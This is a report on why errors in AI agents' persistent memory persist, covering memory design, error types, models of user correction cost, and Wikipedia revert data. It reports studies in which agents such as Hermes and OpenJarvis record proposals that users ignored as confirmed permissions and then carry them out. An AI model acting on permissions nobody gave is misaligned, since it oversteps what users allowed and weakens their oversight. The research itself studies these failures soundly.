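# Correction cost as a practical limit on correcting persistent AI agent memory

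## How AI agents store beliefs and how errors get in

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering questions, editing files, booking travel and sending messages. Many agents now have a persistent memory, which consists of notes about their users and past work that they consult in later conversations. Some of these notes are wrong, and a wrong note keeps affecting the agent's behaviour until somebody fixes it. The time, attention and computation needed to fix an error make up its correction cost. An error tends to stay in memory when fixing it is more trouble than putting up with it.

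Agents need notes because a language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. Its general knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Anything specific to one user has to appear in the context, the text the model receives during a session, which is lost when the session ends. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such models "stateless generators". A longer context window only lets the model read more at once. Memory, as the survey defines it, also requires decisions about what to keep, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete, and a system around the model has to handle those decisions.

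An agent keeps its notes in a memory store, and this report calls each statement in the store a stored belief. "Belief" here means only that the statement is recorded as true, and implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

### One fact from conversation to use

A user asking for dinner ideas might mention that she is vegetarian. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives this as an example of a preference that later answers should respect. Four things have to happen before later answers can respect it.

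A language model usually goes through the conversation, either right after the message or once the session is over, and writes down what looks worth keeping as a short statement, such as "User is vegetarian". Software stores the statement outside the conversation, typically as plain text with some added data such as a date. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for memory errors, describes this as the common design. When the user asks for a restaurant in Lisbon weeks later, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant, or the whole store if it is small, and places them in the context beside the new question. The model uses both in its answer. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* gives dietary preferences as an example of a detail that can refine a restaurant search. It adds that ChatGPT searches the user's history only when the extra context seems likely to help.

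By the time of the restaurant search, the model usually can't see the original conversation and has only the three-word entry to go on. If the user had said "I'm vegetarian this month" and the writing step dropped "this month", the model couldn't tell from the retrieved entry.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, write the process as a chain:

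H → M → M̃ → â

H is the history of conversations, M the store written from it, M̃ the part of the store that is retrieved, and â the action the agent takes. Information can be lost at each arrow. The study tested whether agents respect what a user has and has not agreed to, and traced each failure to the arrow where the needed information was lost. With LangMem, a software library for agent memory, 46% of the errors arose in writing the store. With A-Mem, 55% arose in retrieval. A-Mem kept the user's replies, but a reply like "okay, do that" shares no topic words with a later request, so similarity search missed it. With MemOS, 47% of the errors arose at the last step, when the model already had the right information. A wrong action is therefore weak evidence of a wrong entry in the store, and changing the store doesn't fix mistakes the model makes in using it.

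### Forms of memory store

The simplest store is a list of facts. In ChatGPT's "saved memories", which OpenAI launched in April 2024, each item has its own line, and the user can open the list and read it. OpenJarvis, a personal agent that runs on the user's own devices, keeps the facts it extracts in a similar list in a single file.

A synthesised summary combines many facts into a general account of the user. ChatGPT's newer memory takes this form, and a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" keeps rewriting it. The fact that the user is vegetarian may appear in a sentence about cooking habits, or may shape that sentence without being stated. OpenAI says the summary users see is a high-level view and may leave out details that ChatGPT can still draw on from memory.

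Other agents keep text files. Hermes, another personal agent, has one file about the user, one for general notes, and skill files, which are written instructions for recurring tasks. A belief in a skill file can look quite different from one in a list. For example, the belief that the user is vegetarian might appear as the step "Order from the meat-free menu", which a search for "vegetarian" would miss.

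A searchable database suits larger collections. It may hold whole past conversations, short extracted notes, or a graph of people, things and the relations between them. The agent sees only what each search returns. Hermes keeps a database of past sessions as well as its files, so the same belief can be stored in several places.

A fact can also enter the model's weights, through further training or direct editing. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes text that a system can access and modify piece by piece from information that the model's parameters encode as statistical patterns. The weights contain no line of text such as "User is vegetarian". The paper adds a further form, memory in the model's internal states as it computes. Han and colleagues rate external text as the easiest to inspect and edit, and weights and other internal stores as the hardest, with the weakest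 support for auditing and deletion. The agents and assistants in the studies below keep their notes about users as text.

### Kinds of error

Sometimes a memory store contains things that nobody said. For example, a user asks for one lentil recipe, and the writing step records "User is vegetarian". *ColaBench* (2026), which tests how personal agents apply general knowledge to a particular user, describes a more serious case. A user confirmed taking a prescription pain medicine. The agent recorded the medicine as an opioid, a detail it had made up, and then applied guidance about opioids in its answer to the user.

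A memory system can also attach a true statement to the wrong person. For example, it might record that the user gave up meat when it was the user's sister who did. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory in models that process speech, defines this error as real content from a conversation attached to the wrong speaker, session or fact. An example in *HaluMem* shows how the assistant can cause it. The assistant congratulates a user and credits the support of her friends Linda and Mark. The user replies that the friends were Linda and Joseph, but the memory system saves Mark's name.

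Agents also store opinions and proposals as facts. For example, "I might go vegetarian" becomes "User is vegetarian". *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) found a similar error in meeting assistants, which reported an outcome as decided when the transcript held only inconclusive discussion. In agent memory, the proposal often comes from the assistant. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe an assistant that suggested audiobooks read by their authors over versions read by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when her passport would expire. LangMem still stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks, and when the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the supposed preference without checking.

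Many entries are correct when written but later go out of date. OpenAI describes a traveller who asks for dinner suggestions in Singapore, flies home, and still gets suggestions for Singapore restaurants. A store can also keep an old entry alongside a newer one. Thurrott, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's example of a store that held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". An entry may already be out of date when it is saved. One simulated user in *HaluMem* said that parrots now fascinated him and that he was reconsidering his earlier dislike of them, but the system saved the dislike.

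The last kind of error is applying a belief outside its scope. A user who eats no meat at home may want a steakhouse for a client dinner. In a test by Chen, Chen and colleagues, an assistant offered to turn on video for future calls, and the user agreed "for calls with Leah only". Three of four models then set up a video call with someone else. These models had the full conversation, so the error lay in how they used the agreement. Memory stores make this error more likely when they drop the condition, as OpenJarvis did with most of the limited agreements it saved.

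### Who writes the entries, and how many are wrong

Users ask for very few of these entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The data held 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". They found a request in 84 cases, about 4%, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

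The keyword search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words the paper lists are English and most of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. A second study suggests that this did not matter much. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found that the system had started 95.36% of the updates. Both studies concern the older list of saved memories. According to OpenAI, the newer summary depends even less on explicit requests.

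Most of the memories ChatGPT saved without being asked were fair reports of what users had said. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were grounded in the user's words, but they measured this by word overlap between each entry and the user's whole history, including earlier memories. In their more telling test, a language model rated how well each entry followed from the conversations. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

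| Support for the entry in the user's history | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

About 9% of entries were doubtful, or roughly three per person, given about 32 entries each. For example, one person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but is a guess. Some low ratings were wrong because the fact came from an uploaded file that the rating model could not see. The ratings covered only whether an entry was accurate when it was written, so an entry that correctly recorded a job the user has since left would still get full marks.

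Zaman and Hoque looked at health information and found that ChatGPT stored passing complaints as lasting traits. For example, when a user asked about a cough, ChatGPT recorded that the user has a persistent cough. The entry roughly matches what the user said, but it becomes wrong when the cough ends because it has no end date.

*HaluMem* reports much worse figures. It ran memory systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users, and none of the five systems whose entries it could score reached 62% accuracy across everything they had saved. The conversations were deliberately hard, with the assistant mentioning false but plausible details that the user never confirms, to test whether the system would save them. Accuracy was between 82% and 92% on the facts the systems were meant to capture, so most of the bad entries were about other things. Chen, Niu and colleagues also tested updating,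 and five of six systems missed more than half of the changes they should have made, mainly because they had never saved the earlier fact. ChatGPT was not tested, and little can be inferred from these figures about its error rate in everyday use. They do show that a system that saves more tends to save more bad entries.

### Proposals that the user never accepted

One kind of error seems close to systematic. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran Hermes and OpenJarvis through 18 sessions of conversation for each of ten invented users, then checked what each agent had stored. In every scenario the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as automatically accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version of the history, and in another moves on and asks, "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?"

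| Agent and underlying model | Accepted proposals stored | Ignored proposals stored | Of these, recorded as confirmed | Share of all ignored proposals recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% | 29% |

The 86–100% range applies only to the ignored proposals that reached the store, and many did not. Multiplying the two rates gives the last column, which shows that between a fifth and nearly two thirds of all ignored proposals were recorded as settled by the user. OpenJarvis stored ignored proposals about as often as accepted ones, so the user's answer made almost no difference to what it stored.

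The records had a modest effect on behaviour. With the Qwen model, turning memory on raised the rate at which agents carried out ignored proposals by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. With DeepSeek, agents usually asked for confirmation anyway, and the increases were 6 and 4 points.

The histories were synthetic, and OpenJarvis ships with this memory feature switched off, but the situation is common. In a sample of real conversations with ChatGPT, Chen, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users did not respond to 24% of them, explicitly accepted only 7%, and implicitly accepted another 41% by carrying on with the proposed activity. It is hard to tell whether someone who carries on has agreed to a permanent rule. Memory systems that write "user prefers" in all these cases record a lasting preference that the conversation did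 not establish.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

Errors also enter when the system revises an entry already in the store. *MemTrace* (2026), a study that traces memory errors to their origin, found an example in Mem0, a widely used memory system. A user had made an artwork "last week", which in context meant August. A later update kept the entry's topic but moved the event to October, although nobody had said anything false and there was no new information about the date.

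Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, show how severe such damage can be. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it write lessons into a memory that it revised after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, the model solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over the whole set, it still solved all of them. Both methods used the same correct evidence, which leaves the repeated rewriting as the cause.

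Further tests isolated which part of the rewriting reduced accuracy. On a larger stream of puzzles, accuracy was 43% when the model could rewrite old entries in place, 64% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 77% when the system kept the raw records of past attempts instead of lessons. Each rewrite loses some detail, and the next one starts from that less detailed version. The condition under which a lesson holds is often lost first, so rewriting can also cause scope errors.

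Even with stronger models, four coding agents that had full control over their own memory all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, which was still better than its 40% without memory, so a deteriorating memory can be worth having. The experiments tested lessons about tasks, and a short fact such as "User is vegetarian" has less detail for a rewrite to lose. Synthesised summaries of a user's life are more like these lessons because they also condense many episodes and are revised repeatedly, but nobody has shown that they decay at a similar rate.

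### Correction as a form of oversight

Because the system writes about 95% of entries without being asked, users have little say over what goes into the store. They mostly influence it afterwards, by correcting errors they notice in an entry or in an action that follows from it. Ordinary users cannot retrain the model, so the store is one of the few places where they can make a lasting change to how an agent behaves. This makes correction a practical form of human oversight by one person over one assistant.

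Letting users correct an agent's memory works only if they do so. Otherwise, the agent acts on whatever the writing step produced, including permissions that nobody gave. Better models may not help, since Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that a stronger agent may simply become better at carrying out an arrangement the user never accepted. Han and colleagues ask how a memory system can prove what it remembered and remove it when needed. Even a system that can do both might go uncorrected if checking and removing an entry takes more effort than its user is willing to spend.

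## What correction cost is and when it leaves errors standing

A user tries a vegetarian diet for a month, goes back to eating meat, and finds that her assistant still has "User is vegetarian" in its memory. To correct this, she has to find where the assistant stores the entry, change it, make sure the change worked, and deal with anything the assistant has since based on it, such as a saved shopping list without meat. Correction cost covers all four tasks, starting when she suspects the entry is wrong.

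Researchers have mostly measured correction cost as computation. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which compares methods for repairing agent memory, counts model calls and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. *Belief Memory* (2026) puts a wrong conclusion into a memory store and counts "correction steps", the updates needed before the right conclusion stably outranks the wrong one in searches. Neither measure includes the user's time, which is probably the largest item for someone correcting her own assistant, so the examples below use minutes.

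### Finding, changing, checking and cleaning up

Finding the mistaken belief can take the longest, because a bad answer can come from a store with no wrong entries. The failures *MemTrace* lists include facts the system never captured and facts it deleted. In those cases, searching the store for a bad entry wastes the user's time.

Users also tend to be vague about what is wrong. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) treats "something is off here" as typical of real corrections, and finds that within a conversation such a remark works far less well than one that names the faulty part. The user can find the faulty part by searching the stored memories. *Reclaim Evaluation* instead has the system keep the original source of each conclusion and work the conclusion out again. With the source available, vague corrections worked as well as precise ones.

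Telling an assistant that a belief is wrong may change little beyond the current conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that go along with a user's mistaken claim and carry it into their notes. In the agent Hermes, retracting the claim over two turns of conversation lowered the rate of later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while using two turns to edit the stored notes lowered it to 30.3%. In OpenClaw, another personal agent, the rate fell from 37.9% to 35.1% with retraction and to 31.6% with editing. Editing the notes reduced the failure rate about twice as much as retraction in the same number of turns.

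Checking a correction requires looking at more than the changed entry. *KEEPER* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite a text memory during long tasks, follows one agent whose memory said that it was in a bathroom and that a pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, and some updates later the room was wrong again. Someone who checked only the room right after the correction would have missed both problems.

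Correcting a stored error includes correcting its copies and any derived memories, which are beliefs the agent produced from other stored beliefs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* describes a case in which a memory belonging to the wrong user recorded a flight's airline as Qantas instead of ANA, and a summary of the trip contained the same error. One repair method fixed the immediate answer but missed the summary, so the error came back. Another removed the summary but left the original entry. Wiping the memory would have removed both, but it would also have deleted all twelve active memories.

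*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that when a fact changes, the conclusions that become wrong can be far fewer than those that relied on it. In one controlled test, systems that tracked what each conclusion depended on had to rework 44–57% fewer conclusions and stayed close to the best possible accuracy. A user without such a record has to check every conclusion or risk leaving errors uncorrected.

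### What the term leaves out

The harm an error does is a reason to correct it, but has no fixed relation to the correction cost. A wrong entry about a nut allergy could put someone in hospital, yet might take ten seconds to delete. A misspelt nickname does almost no damage, even if it has spread through forty files and would take an afternoon to remove.

A user has to notice an error before she can correct it. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on how memory shapes what agents do, describes outdated or wrongly scoped information that guides an agent's actions while staying hidden. A user in that position doesn't try to correct the information because she doesn't know it is wrong, so making correction easier wouldn't help her.

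Deleting a wrong belief doesn't supply the right one. *StateWise* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with a correct memory record, a corrupted one, or none. Deleting the corrupted record reduced the harm, but the agents then lacked information they needed to finish the task. Deletion is often the easiest option, and it may be enough for a belief like "User is vegetarian", but not when the agent needs the correct fact, such as a delivery address.

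Correction cost is also different from an agent's willingness to be corrected, which AI safety researchers call corrigibility. An agent can agree to every correction and still take a lot of work to correct, if agreeing doesn't change the files where the belief is stored. But if the belief is one line in a text file that the user can open, she can delete the line even if the agent would have objected.

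### When a person fixes an error

Suppose that a user has noticed a wrong belief and is deciding whether to do anything about it. A simple rule is that she fixes it when

a · s · n · h > C

- n is the number of times she expects the belief to come into play in future.
- h is the loss each time, in minutes.
- a is the share of that loss which falls on her.
- s is the chance that the fix lasts.
- C is the correction cost, also in minutes.

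The left side is what she can expect to gain from a fix. The rule is a simplification devised for this report, and nobody has fitted it to real users' behaviour, but it shows which quantities matter and how they combine.

Suppose the former vegetarian expects to ask about food 18 more times, and that she spends two minutes asking again after each meat-free answer. She thinks a fix has a 70% chance of lasting. Finding the entry, changing it, testing it in a new session and going through the saved lists would take 20 minutes.

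| Situation | Expected gain (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bears the whole loss | 1 × 0.7 × 18 × 2 = 25.2 | 20 | Fixes it |
| Half the loss falls on someone else | 0.5 × 0.7 × 18 × 2 = 12.6 | 20 | Leaves it |
| She can work around it in half a minute | 1 × 0.7 × 18 × 0.5 = 6.3 | 20 | Leaves it |

The second row could describe two people who share an assistant for planning meals. A fix is worth 25.2 minutes to the household and takes 20, so one of them ought to make it. But each would gain only 12.6 minutes herself, so neither does. This can also happen in an office where one person knows about the error and her colleagues deal with most of the consequences.

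The chance that a fix lasts, s, matters as much as the other factors, and users learn about it from experience. If the vegetarian entry returns after the user's first attempt to correct it, she might reasonably lower her estimate of s from 0.7 to 0.5. The gain then falls to 18 minutes and a second attempt is no longer worth making, so an error that comes back once is more likely to stay.

The loss per use, h, is an average, so it can hide rare and serious outcomes. A 1% chance of a ruined client dinner that takes 200 minutes to put right also averages two minutes per use. A user who has seen only small annoyances will probably leave the dinner out of her estimate of h, which makes the error seem less worth fixing than it is.

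### Why workarounds keep errors alive

The third row is the most troublesome because the user is behaving sensibly. A workaround compensates for a wrong memory each time without correcting it. She spends half a minute adding "I eat meat" to each request. Over 18 requests this takes nine minutes, less than half the time the fix would take.

Even a correction that was certain to last would save her only nine minutes, less than the 20 minutes it would take to make. At a 70% chance of success, she would need to expect at least 58 requests before the correction saved more time than it took. Each request she completes leaves fewer for a correction to improve, so she will never fix an error she works around today unless her plans change or correction gets easier.

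Correcting an error therefore has to take less time than working around it, not just less time than the error would waste. Here, that makes the limit about six minutes instead of 20. Better assistants may make this limit harder to meet, because the workaround works better when a model follows prompt instructions more dependably.

A less visible drawback of the workaround is that it protects only the requests she adds it to. If the assistant orders groceries overnight, she isn't there to override the stored belief with a prompt, and the system's background summaries will continue to describe her as vegetarian. Suppose four of the 18 uses happen without her and each takes ten minutes to put right. The remaining loss is then 14 × 0.5 + 4 × 10 = 47 minutes, a fix is worth 32.9 minutes, and she should make it after all. Users therefore have more reason to correct agents that do more work unattended,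 provided the users find out what happened.

### Putting it off

People may put off a fix even when they would gain from making it. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof models repeated decisions in which each mistake does little harm but the total harm can be large. His example is a box of clothes that his friend Joseph Stiglitz had left with him in India. Akerlof expected that mailing it to the United States would take a full day's work, and every morning for over eight months he decided to do it the next day.

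*Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), a blog post, quotes the passage in which Akerlof models this. Sending the box costs c on any day, and each day of delay loses x. The box can go at no cost with a friend's shipment on date T. Effort today feels more pressing than the same effort tomorrow, so Akerlof keeps planning to send the box tomorrow. From T − c/x onwards, too few days remain to justify the cost, so he waits for the shipment.

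Correcting a memory works in much the same way. Suppose a fix takes 20 minutes and has an expected saving of 25.2 minutes, as in the first row of the table, but effort now feels 10% heavier than effort later. Doing the fix now then feels like 22 minutes of work. Waiting until the next request spares the user two felt minutes and loses the 1.4 minutes she would expect to save on one request, so she waits. The same reasoning applies at the next request. After four postponements, only 14 requests remain and the expected saving is 19.6 minutes. That is less time than the fix takes, so it is no longer worthwhile even for someone who feels no reluctance.

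*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) finds that whether a person ever completes a task depends on its immediate cost compared with what a short delay would lose, and very little on the long-run benefit. In its model, severe procrastination also requires some naivety, meaning that people underestimate how likely they are to put the task off again. An attractive extra option can make procrastination worse, because a person may drop a quick, useful job in favour of a more thorough one that she never does. For the same reason, a user who means to go through her assistant's whole memory some weekend might leave the one wrong entry uncorrected.

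Research on paperwork suggests that these effects can be large. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein (2019) uses the economist Richard Thaler's word "sludge" for the friction people meet when they try to get something done. He points out that even fully rational people can miss out on a benefit if the time, the information they need and the frustration outweigh its value to them. Biases such as inertia make the problem worse.

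Sunstein describes an experiment in which people could claim a payment by mailing in a form. Participants put their chance of mailing it within 30 days at about 80%, but 31% did. Telling them that fewer than a third of earlier participants had mailed the form made no difference, nor did sending two reminders. When the researchers removed the need to print and sign a certification page, the share rose to about 54%. In a second study, about 1% of parents signed up for text messages about their children's progress when asked whether they wanted them. A simpler sign-up raised this to 8%, and automatic enrolment raised it to 96%.

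If assistants are similar, a notice inviting users to review their memories would do less than removing a step from the correction process. The comparison is loose, though, because people with a payment form know that it exists and when it is due. A user may not know that a memory is wrong, so a reminder could help her in a way it couldn't help them, by getting her to look. Correction cost is also a wider idea than sludge, which Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines as "excessive or unjustified frictions", because it includes worthwhile work, such as the part of the 20 minutes that goes on testing whether the fix worked.

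### Designing for correction

Software designers have been treating correction as a cost for decades. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in her calendar. It estimated the probability that she wanted this and acted only if acting had a higher expected value than doing nothing. Write B for the gain from a wanted action and L for the loss from an unwanted one. Acting then pays when the probability is above

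p* = L / (L + B)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the program should act when it is more than 50% sure. If an unwanted action is three times as bad as a wanted one is good, it should be more than 75% sure. For probabilities in a middle range, LookOut could ask the user.

L should include the work of undoing a mistake, so a program should be surer before it does something that is harder to undo. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain, partly to avoid "costly undoing or backtracking". He was writing about actions, but the same rule applies to saving beliefs. An assistant whose memories take 20 minutes to correct should require better evidence before saving one than an assistant whose memories take 20 seconds to correct.

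Two decades later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). Eight of the guidelines correspond to principles Horvitz had set out. They had 49 practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 widely used products. Under the ninth guideline, "Support efficient correction", designers should make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong".

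Early testers confused this guideline with another about global settings, and the same confusion is easy to make with memory. A switch that turns memory off is quick to use, but the user loses the good entries along with the bad one. The guideline that systems should make clear why they did what they did was among the most violated. Such violations make correction harder, because users need this kind of explanation to find the belief behind a wrong answer.

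Microsoft's *Support efficient correction*, a web page on the ninth guideline, gives the example of a driver who edits a suggested route to avoid roadworks. The edit fixes today's route, but if the app still treats the road as clear, the driver has to make the same edit tomorrow. The easy correction to the output is then only a workaround for an error in what the app has stored. Microsoft also describes a design that uses the edit as feedback for later behaviour. Applied to memory, this would let the half minute a user now spends on a workaround correct the stored error too, so the user wouldn't have to choose between them. Taking back a claim in conversation with Hermes and OpenClaw has a weak effect, which suggests that personal agents don't yet reliably use corrections this way.

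### How many errors remain

The decisions of many users about many errors add up to a stock of wrong beliefs. Let m be the number of new errors that enter a store each month. Let k be the share of standing errors that people correct in a month, and d the share that expire by themselves, for example because a trip is over and nobody asks about it again. The stock stops growing when as many errors leave as enter, which happens at

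m / (k + d)

If a whole office shares an agent that gains 20 new errors a month, and the monthly rates k and d are both 0.1, the stock settles at 20 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 100 errors. At that level, people correct ten errors each month and another ten expire.

| Change | Stock of errors | Corrections per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| People correct errors at twice the rate (k = 0.2) | 67 | 13 |
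| Half as many errors enter (m = 10) | 50 | 5 |

Doubling the correction rate cuts the stock of errors by only a third, because some of the errors people now catch would have expired anyway. Halving the number of new errors halves both the stock and the correction work. If errors never expired, the two changes would reduce the stock equally, so the case for prevention is strongest where errors expire quickly.

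Correction cost affects k, which is the rate at which people notice errors multiplied by the share of noticed errors that are worth fixing to the person who noticed them. If the office notices 20% of its standing errors each month and half of those are worth fixing to whoever noticed them, k is 0.1 per month.

The formula applies the same correction rate to all errors, so it underestimates how many remain. Suppose that half of the new errors are worth fixing and people correct them at a rate of 0.2, while the other half are never worth fixing. The average rate for new errors is still 0.1, but the first group settles at 33 errors and the second at 100, for a total of 133. Three quarters of the remaining errors will therefore never be fixed.

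Errors can also produce new errors. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this in agents that draw lessons from their own past work, and call it error reproduction. A faulty lesson affects how the agent does its next task, and the error reappears in the lessons drawn from the record of that task. If each standing error produced 0.05 new ones a month, the office's stock of errors would settle at 20 / (0.2 − 0.05), or 133 again. At 0.2 new ones a month, the stock would keep growing.

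### The argument and the objections to it

The case that correction cost limits people's control over agent memory rests on four premises.

1. An error in a memory store persists until something removes it.
2. Removing it falls mostly to users.
3. A user who knows of an error weighs her own gain from a fix against what the fix costs her.
4. The cost often wins.

If all four hold, memory stores will keep many errors that it would be worthwhile, for everyone affected, to remove.

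One objection to the first premise is that many errors expire. Expiry accounts for half of the correction in the office example, and it could account for nearly all of it for temporary matters such as a trip or a cold. It helps much less with beliefs that have no natural end, such as a diet or a permission that the user never gave. Contrary evidence doesn't reliably correct such beliefs either. The agent in *KEEPER* kept its claim about the pot even after repeatedly observing that the pot was empty.

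The second premise may go out of date, since agents can correct themselves and computation is less scarce than a user's attention. They do this best when something in the store contradicts the error. In *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of diagnosis and repair, a model working without feedback found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases where the researchers had planted a false value. Correcting an error that appears in every record probably requires a signal from outside the memory, and for facts about a user's life, the most likely source is the user. Users may not have good tools for making these corrections. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports on research that found users have less control over what chatbots store about them than companies have promised.

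The objection to the third premise is that ignorance is the real obstacle, because people can't weigh the cost of fixing an error they haven't noticed. This could make correction cost almost irrelevant. If the office noticed only 2% of its standing errors each month, even free and instant correction would reduce them only from 200 to 167. But the two obstacles are partly linked, because someone who expects a fix to be tedious or to fail has little reason to look for errors. How much correction cost matters in practice depends on how often users notice errors, which is an empirical question.

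The fourth premise can be true without being a problem, because friction keeps out bad corrections as well as good ones. Users misremember things, and sometimes the person typing is someone else, such as a flatmate or a thief. Sunstein and Gosset (2020), in *Optimal Sludge?*, make a similar point about paperwork for public programmes, which screens out both ineligible and eligible people. The best correction cost is therefore unlikely to be zero.

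Friction is still a poor filter, because it selects for how determined a person is, which has no direct connection to whether the correction is true. A fraudster will spend 20 minutes changing a payment address, but a user whose dietary record is out of date won't spend that long fixing it. Keeping the evidence for each belief may protect the memory better. When *Reclaim Evaluation* told models that a correct part of their reasoning was mistaken, those with access to the original source were not misled, and they still responded to true corrections.

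## Wikis: when anyone can undo an error

If errors persist because fixing them takes too much effort, they should disappear quickly where fixing them takes almost none. Wikipedia is close to a test of this. Readers can correct most articles without asking permission and undo someone else's change in seconds. The site also keeps old versions of its articles public, so researchers can measure how long errors lasted.

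### How reversal works

*Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) describes how a wiki records and undoes edits. Each article has a page history, which lists every saved version with its date, its author's username or internet address, and a link to what changed. To revert an article, an editor picks an earlier version and makes it the current one again.

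Reverting an article takes the same effort whether a vandal has changed one word or pasted in ten thousand. The editor doesn't need to know what the article should say, because the revert restores the old text, which also fills the gap that deleting the error would leave.

Editors find damage mainly through the "recent changes" page, which lists the latest edits across the site, and watchlists, which alert them to changes to articles they follow. Checking edits takes far more work than undoing the bad ones. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) assumed that a person needs 30 seconds to judge whether an edit is damaging, and they classed about 5% of versions as damaged. At those rates, a volunteer who checks edits at random would spend about ten minutes finding each damaged version, then remove it almost at once. Checking every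 edit once would have taken 28,000 people working five minutes a day each.

A revert works best right after the damage, because restoring an old version also discards any good edits made since. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a claim that he was a college student and a frequent liar. The next day, someone deleted the false text by hand but didn't restore the introduction. Five more versions followed before an editor fully repaired the article in February 2006.

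Vandals and stubborn editors can undo edits just as easily. Viégas and colleagues found that two users editing the "Chocolate" article reversed each other through 12 consecutive versions because they disagreed about whether a kind of chocolate sculpture called "coulage" existed. Easy reversal therefore favours accuracy only if the people who care about accuracy outnumber or outlast those who don't.

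### How long obvious damage lasts

Viégas and colleagues studied Wikipedia's archive from May 2003. Editors often disagree about what counts as vandalism, so the researchers measured mass deletions, which a computer could recognise. They counted a version as a mass deletion if it was at least 90% smaller than the page's previous maximum size, excluding redirects and edits by administrators.

| Type of edit | Number | Median survival | Mean survival |
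|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deletion | 3,574 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 days |
| Mass deletion that left an obscenity | 47 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 days |

Half of the mass deletions were undone within three minutes, but the mean is about 4,000 times the median, so some must have lasted for weeks or longer. On closer inspection, many of the deletions seemed well intentioned, so the researchers measured the obscene ones separately. The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, later reported a similar pattern for vandalism in general. The median time to repair was four minutes, but some subtle cases lasted for months or years.

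Survival time matters less than how many people read the damaged version. Wikipedia had no usable traffic logs for most of the years that Priedhorsky and colleagues studied, so they took each article's traffic in spring 2007 and scaled it back:

views then = views now × (site traffic then / site traffic now) × (number of articles now / number of articles then)

By this formula, an article with 1,000 views a day in April 2007 had about 298 a day in June 2004. The method assumes that the relative popularity of articles stays roughly the same.

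They counted a version as damaged if a later editor restored an earlier one and either left a comment about repairing vandalism or used an anti-vandalism tool. They found 2.1 million incidents between September 2002 and October 2006. Editors repaired 42% of them within one estimated view. Over the whole period, a reader had a 0.37% chance of opening a damaged article, but this had risen to 0.67% by the last month.

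The remaining incidents were much harder to remove. The last column below is calculated from the survival figures, assuming for simplicity that the chance of repair stays constant within each range.

| Views so far | Incidents still unrepaired | Chance that the next view brings a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | about 1 in 60 |
| 100 | 11% | about 1 in 340 |
| 1,000 | 0.75% | about 1 in 3,600 |

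An additional reader was less likely to lead to a repair the longer the damage had been there. Some of this decline is an artefact of busy pages, where hundreds of people may read an article in the few minutes an editor takes to respond. But damage that gets past the first checks is also likely to be harder to see, or to be on a page that few editors visit.

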